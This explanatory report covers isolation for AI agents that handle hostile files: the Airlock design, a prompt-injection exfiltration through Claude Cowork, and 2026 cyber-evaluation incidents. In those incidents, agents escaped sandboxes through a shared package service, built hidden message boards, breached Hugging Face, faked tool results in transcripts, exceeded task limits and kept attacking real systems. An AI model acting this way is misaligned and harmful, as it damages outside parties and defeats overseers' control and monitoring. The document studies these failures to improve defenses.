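Airlock is designed to keep its checks working even if hostile code takes over the agent's whole virtual machine. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published the design in *Airlock* in November 2026. Airlock builds on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents.

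In OpenShell, a small program called the broker starts the agent inside a container. The broker uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can access and seccomp to intercept its network calls. It passes each call to a supervisor outside the container, which checks the operator's policy, adds any credentials and opens the connection. The supervisor often runs in another container on the same machine, so an attacker who takes over the kernel they share can control both containers.

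Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and keeps the supervisor, policies, credentials and logs in a second. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor and its firmware prevent the host from reading either machine's private memory and prevent each machine from reading the other's. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, so it has to send every file and network request to the second machine.

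If the hostile test program tries to read the SSH key, the kernel in the agent's machine passes the request to a file server in the second machine, where a policy engine allows or refuses it. An attacker who took over the agent's kernel might remove Landlock's restrictions, but could not change the rules in the second machine.

The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request before it opens a connection. The agent has only imitation keys, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved services. A stolen imitation key does not work anywhere else.

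The second machine also logs each connection and file decision and copies the log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but cannot change old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. An attacker who later takes over the second machine therefore cannot hide the encrypted web connections that hostile code has already made, though the last few seconds of file records may be missing.

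### What Airlock trusts and leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything in the agent's machine and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may help the attacker. They trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the second machine, including a full Linux kernel and a file server that must process requests written by the attacker. Nobody has formally verified this software the way seL4's developers verified their kernel, so a bug in it could still defeat the checks.

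They exclude physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, and attempts to make the system unavailable. Timing and other covert channels remain, and an attacker who also controls the host would have more of them. Operators need extra protection for stored files if the attacker might alter the disk or replace it with an old copy.

Airlock also does not check whether an allowed action is a good idea. Hostile code can still misuse any connection that the policy allows. A false claim in a malware sample can mislead the agent into writing a false verdict, and the ledger would accurately record all the steps that led to it.

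### Airlock's measurements

Airlock depends on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but its developers could not buy a processor that supported the architecture. They tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and measured speed on a Radxa development board, where software imitated the missing features, so the speed results are approximate. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because it should handle interrupts from network cards and disks more efficiently.

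They compared communication between Airlock's two virtual machines with communication inside one.

| Test | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds | 12% lower |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds | 118% higher |
| Socket throughput | Same-machine baseline | 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits a second | 51% to 70% lower |
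| Small writes, each saved to disk before the next | Same-machine baseline | About 2.5 times the delay | 35% lower throughput |

Other file tests showed at most a 14% loss. Socket speed stayed within 13% of the baseline when the programs ran in separate containers on one machine. The drop with Airlock is large, but even its slowest result was faster than most internet connections. The drop would matter more for an agent that moves large builds or memory dumps between the two machines.

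The team then gave an agent 12 tasks, such as searching the web and working with images, and ran each six times in each setup. The average time rose by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the language model. Time spent on local work rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds to the total, mainly because each new encrypted connection had to wait about a quarter of a second.

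Crash triage can involve long builds and many debugger runs, so the 33% increase may be a better estimate of its slowdown than the 7%. Some of the measured slowdown may come from having fewer resources, since the baseline agent could use three processor cores and 3 gigabytes of memory, while Airlock reserved one core and 1 gigabyte for the second machine.

In the baseline, OpenShell also ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The 7% is therefore the overhead of adding a second machine, and does not include the overhead of moving an agent from an ordinary container into the first one. The tests did not check whether the agent completed the tasks correctly.

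### Comparing speed and compatibility

Available speed figures for the other layers come from different computers and measure different things, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Option | Start-up | Running cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Almost immediate | Very low | Docker, plain SSH and most database tools fail in Claude Code's sandbox |
| Ordinary container | Usually under a second | Close to running on the host | Runs most Linux tools, but not tests that may crash the kernel |
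| gVisor | Similar to a container | Little for computation, but 10 to 200 times slower when constantly opening and closing files | Some programs need Linux features that gVisor lacks |
| Firecracker | About an eighth of a second for a minimal guest | A few megabytes of memory besides the guest's own | Needs hardware virtualization and is designed for Linux guests |
| Full virtual machine | Often several seconds or more | Memory and disk for a complete system | Runs Windows and most existing tools |
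| Airlock | Two virtual machines must start | 7% longer on the agent tasks | Needs processors that were not yet on sale when its developers tested it |

The Firecracker figures come from Amazon's 2020 description and are for a very small guest. A crash-triage worker with a debugger, compilers and a large project takes longer to get ready. Restoring a snapshot can avoid much of that delay.

The gVisor range is Anthropic's figure for file-heavy work, but a fuzzer that mostly repeats calculations in memory may hardly slow down. An operator should test the actual job before choosing a layer, because the type of layer alone is a poor predictor of how much it will slow the job down.

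Windows malware still needs a full virtual machine or a physical machine. For crashing inputs and packages on Linux, a microVM is usually worth its short start-up delay because the hostile code gets its own kernel. A microVM may not work inside a rented virtual machine, which often lacks nested virtualization.

Strong isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies asked Anthropic why their security monitoring software could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears only as a hypervisor process. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. An operator who detonates malware needs a monitor inside the virtual machine and a network record outside it, because malware that takes over the machine can falsify the monitor's reports.

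### Secrets and open networks inside the boundary

Claude Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed in one reported attack, but the attacker still obtained the user's files. A hostile file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's file-storage service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The virtual machine's proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to reach.

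This path was already allowed, so a better hypervisor would not have helped. Anthropic concluded that allowing a website allows everything the website can do, including functions the operator never meant to use. It added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own temporary key.

The new proxy blocks the attack researchers reported. It may be less suitable for malware analysis because it runs in the guest, where a sample with administrator rights might be able to interfere with it. A malware laboratory should enforce the same rule outside the guest, where the sample can't reach it.

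An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed that the agent's judgment was no substitute for isolation. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the safeguards that look for suspicious text had little to detect. Hiding the credentials from Claude or blocking the connection would have prevented the theft.

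OpenAI's *Sandbox security* follows the same reasoning. It warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment, and recommends both using virtual machines and limiting connections to a short list of approved destinations. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These rules are still needed after OpenAI's move to microVMs, which the next section covers.

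In Codex's cloud version, a setup stage can use the network and any secrets it needs to install packages. OpenAI then deletes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts.

This order suits crash triage because the service can install its tools before it copies in the crashing file. It would not protect a scanner that installed a suspicious package during setup, because the package's code would run while the secrets were present and the network was open. The operator has to complete the setup with trusted files, remove the secrets and close the network before bringing in the package.

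## Cyber evaluations of 2026 in which agents reached real systems

Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet does little good if the sandbox can still reach another machine that is online. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out through an internal package service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic soon disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real people and systems, using connections that were already open.

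All three organizations were running cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. These are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The cases differ mainly in how the evaluators set up the network.

| Organization | Internet access it intended | How agents reached outside systems | Type of failure |
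|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly, but packages through an internal service | They exploited flaws in that service | Escape |
| AISI | Open, so that agents could download tools | They used the connection AISI provided | Path left open by choice |
| Anthropic | None | They used a connection left on by mistake | Misconfiguration |

### The package service that OpenAI's runs shared

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. The containers in this incident had no direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them reach its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches missing ones from public registries.

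This is a common and sensible way to reduce outside connections, but Artifactory had internet access, so an agent that gained control of Artifactory's requests could also go online. Many runs also used the same login, so an agent could leave a file in Artifactory that an agent in another container could read.

Agents used these shared credentials to build a message board without exploiting any flaw. By the definitions used here, that was an open path. Getting Artifactory to contact other websites required exploiting flaws, some previously unknown, so it was an escape. Patching those flaws would not necessarily stop agents from leaving each other messages.

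### Warning signs from May to July

The first messages appeared during training. On May 8 an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but could not reach them. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

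The next stage involved ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which agents try to exploit specified flaws in existing software. On June 26, agents working on it gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

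Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down late on July 4. While investigating, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes it knew agents had exploited. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service, which had been online for less than two days.

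The repairs dealt with the flaws OpenAI had found but kept the same network design. Agents in every run could still reach a complicated program that had internet access, and they only needed to find another flaw in it.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, but staff had seen it in late May and again on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Scanning a network can look like normal behavior in a hacking test, which makes the June decision easier to understand. But the responders already knew that the agents were using a service outside the exercise, and that was a better reason to stop the run than the scanning.

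### From the package service to Hugging Face

On July 8, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service by putting their messages in folder names. Removing the shared login had not prevented this. Their use of folder names to communicate is a modern case of Lampson's confinement problem.

The next day, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their containers. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network rules blocked it even though the container had failed, but they did not cover the route through Artifactory, a shared service, which the agent used to get around them.

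Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and relayed their traffic through its internet connection. Modal said that its platform and isolation had not been breached.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset. On July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and a Hugging Face server that processed it returned credentials for the company's production systems. Later that day agents began running commands on the servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of them, gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

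Hugging Face's servers had the same weakness as the compromised package scanner, because they processed strangers' files and held credentials for other systems.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a security notice on July 16 saying that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after somebody had notified the FBI.

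At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory, and this alert led OpenAI to its own agents. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems. In one run, they found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting each agent's container after its run would not have removed this material, because it was in the shared service.

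OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for credentials, including some for the monitoring tool. They had also broken out of a container and taken control of the machine hosting it.

On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies compared their evidence and established the connection, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. It shut down the research model's known workloads by July 23, but later found another version of the model and stopped it on July 29.

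Five boundaries gave way over the course of the incident.

| Boundary | What failed | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between separate runs | A shared service that agents could write to | Agents exchanged messages, tools and credentials | OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers |
| Between the package service and the internet | Flaws in Artifactory | Agents reached outside systems | OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches |
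| Around the agent's container | A weakness OpenAI has not specified | Agents controlled the surrounding virtual machine | OpenAI required microVMs for these research workloads |
| Around the container running Artifactory | A publicly known kernel flaw | Agents controlled the host and moved into the cluster | OpenAI started rebuilding the cluster |
| Around Hugging Face's dataset servers | Flaws in the software that processed uploads, and credentials on the servers | Agents reached other production systems | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 |

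OpenAI does not report any agent breaking through a hypervisor, so stronger virtual machines alone would not have closed the main route to Hugging Face.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

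That is strong evidence that being stuck was related to the agents' behavior, but it does not show that impossible tasks alone caused it. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board, and an agent stuck on a hard task probably worked longer. Either could have given an agent more time to find the others.

OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the targets, but those targets are not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that a larger share, 30% to 40%, cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some of the correct flags by another route. OpenAI's scoring software checked only the flag, so it would have accepted flags obtained that way.

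Training probably also contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the model that led the attack and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that some received rewards after doing so. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Its high score made similar behavior more likely in later tasks.

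### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

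The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to generate the flags. The agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check. The agents could therefore have submitted the flags days earlier.

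Messages on the board strongly influenced the agents. Of 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task but helped because other agents asked or because the information might be useful to the group. These messages worked much like prompt injections, although no outside attacker had written them.

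The investigation also found that an agent's transcript is not always a reliable record of what it did. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All of these appear to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read. An operator can guard against such tampering by recording activity outside any machine the agent might control, as Airlock does.

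Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They could not run the main research model, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report.

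The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and sometimes accepting the attacking agents' point of view too readily. The evidence that agents communicated and attacked is still convincing, because the investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and checked selected transcripts by hand. Their explanations of why the agents acted are less certain.

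### OpenAI's redesign and what it costs researchers

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines. It restricts their network access at two layers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, so that the second should still block an agent that defeats the first. The company is also adding controls to prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network rules.

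OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research container system. High-risk workloads may use only a service that provides cached internet content, and only for specific tasks. Other research teams need approval for each use, including any live downloads.

The cached-content service could become another shared route out if agents can control its requests or write to it. An earlier web service became such a route in May, when agents allowed to browse through it used exposed logins to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a relay there.

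OpenAI is also trying to stop bad runs faster. Models monitor agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is building tools to stop every run of an evaluation at once, and to end runs automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert.

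OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an urgent alert more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because it sets out what staff should do when they are unsure, as they were in June.

These changes make research less convenient. Agents can no longer fetch whatever package they need through Artifactory, so researchers have to prepare software in advance or use an approved source. Under the pause rule, a false alarm can interrupt a long experiment. During the response, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It has not published how much research time it lost, so outsiders cannot weigh that loss against the benefit.

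### AISI's open connection

AISI ran each agent in a virtual machine and gave it internet access so that it could download tools. It tested seven models over 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. These included the attempt, described earlier, to add malicious code to an open-source project. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

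Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and account details on GitHub, the website where developers share code, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a login token that another company's model had left in public. Although the agents ran in separate virtual machines, GitHub let them pass information to one another, as Artifactory did at OpenAI.

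The task instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they should leave alone, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the exercise. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

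AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on July 19, though AISI had far fewer runs to stop. In both cases, agents had more time before the alert than after it.

AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to evaluations of this kind. It will require a reason for allowing internet access and introduce monitors that can block actions during a run. These changes make the evaluations somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker could search anywhere for tools.

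A list of approved websites would not be enough, as the Claude Cowork attack showed. Agents need GitHub because it hosts many security tools, but these agents also used it to contact real developers and submit malicious code. A better rule would allow downloads from GitHub but block logins and uploads, much like GQ's narrow rules for control traffic. AISI could also download the tools itself and keep the network closed, but agents would then be limited to the tools AISI had thought to include.

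### Anthropic's unintended connection

In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations and was running the tests, left agents with internet access they should not have had. The agents had been told they had no access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which agents had broken into real companies' systems.

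One incident was the theft of credentials from the package scanner. In another, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Agents in four runs had trouble reaching the practice target, so they attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the third, an agent searched about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as real.

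OpenAI reports a similar incident in Irregular's tests, in which one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, also through a connection left on by mistake. Testing the connection from inside the sandbox before the run could have exposed the error in both companies' evaluations.

The figure of six runs out of 141,006 does not measure how often agents misuse an open connection, because Anthropic's review covered runs that could have had internet access, and many may not have had it. The first search also missed a set of runs that did have access. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

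Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found no other case of similar or greater severity. The search covered far more than cyber evaluations and is better evidence that the company has found the serious cases, though it still relies on software to detect them.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the agents appeared to believe that everything was simulated. After a fuller investigation, it had concluded by September that agents also interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

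Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably in tests, but a separate monitor that reviewed agents' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident. It classified the incident as causing no real harm because the agent had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. A network monitor would not have depended on those statements, because it should alert on any connection to a public address.

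Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for its partners. Cyber evaluations should have no internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model, and the partner should check this before every evaluation. The instructions should state what the agent may attack and forbid it to use the internet, instead of claiming that no connection exists. A live monitor should end any run that goes outside those limits.

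Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it put these rules in place. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The partner's check takes much less time than the pauses and directly addresses the original mistake.

### Agents told to attack, without the usual safeguards

All these agents were told to break into something. They also ran without safeguards that the companies use in their public products, because the evaluators wanted to measure the models' full ability. The cases therefore cannot show how often an ordinary crash-triage agent would attack an outsider.

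OpenAI has some early evidence that the instructions and software surrounding a model affect this behavior. It built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside an ExploitGym task. In some tests, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the setup used in OpenAI's public products than with the research setup. OpenAI's technical report names ChatGPT's setup in one passage and Codex's in another, so it is unclear which produced the result or whether both did. OpenAI does not give the actual rates.

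Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. It would cut 700 attacking agents to seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face logins. But fewer agents would have had less help from the message board, so the real effect could be larger than in this rough calculation.

OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

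People who analyze hostile files may have to turn off some cyber filters, because legitimate work on malware and exploits can look like an attack. Wijk and colleagues had this problem when reading the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI had to turn off the cyber filters on the model they were using. Anthropic also reduces these safeguards for some partners doing defensive work. A malware analyst should therefore check which safeguards are active before relying on results from an ordinary product.

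### What applies to agents that analyze hostile files

The evidence about network design applies more directly than the evidence about behavior. A malware sample that takes over a sandbox could use the same kind of shared service that OpenAI's agents used, even if the agent analyzing it behaves perfectly. Operators should check where each service can connect and whether one job can leave anything for another to read, including in package caches, sample databases and the place where agents save their reports.

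An analysis agent may also face a task it cannot complete. A crash may never happen again, or a sample may do nothing because its control server has disappeared. Evaluators can check that their exercises have a solution, but a triage service often cannot know in advance whether a task can be completed. The service should let the agent report failure and end the job without treating this as an error. Anthropic's fourth incident gives some support for this, since the agent broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Nobody has measured how much an easy way to stop would help.

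Alerts need a different standard in this work because analysts may expect malware to scan networks and attempt break-ins. Any attempt to reach the management network, another job's files or an unapproved outside address should stop the run before anyone investigates why it happened. This will interrupt some harmless jobs, but the operator can usually restart them from a clean copy. The stop control has to work from outside the sandbox and use credentials that no analysis machine can reach.
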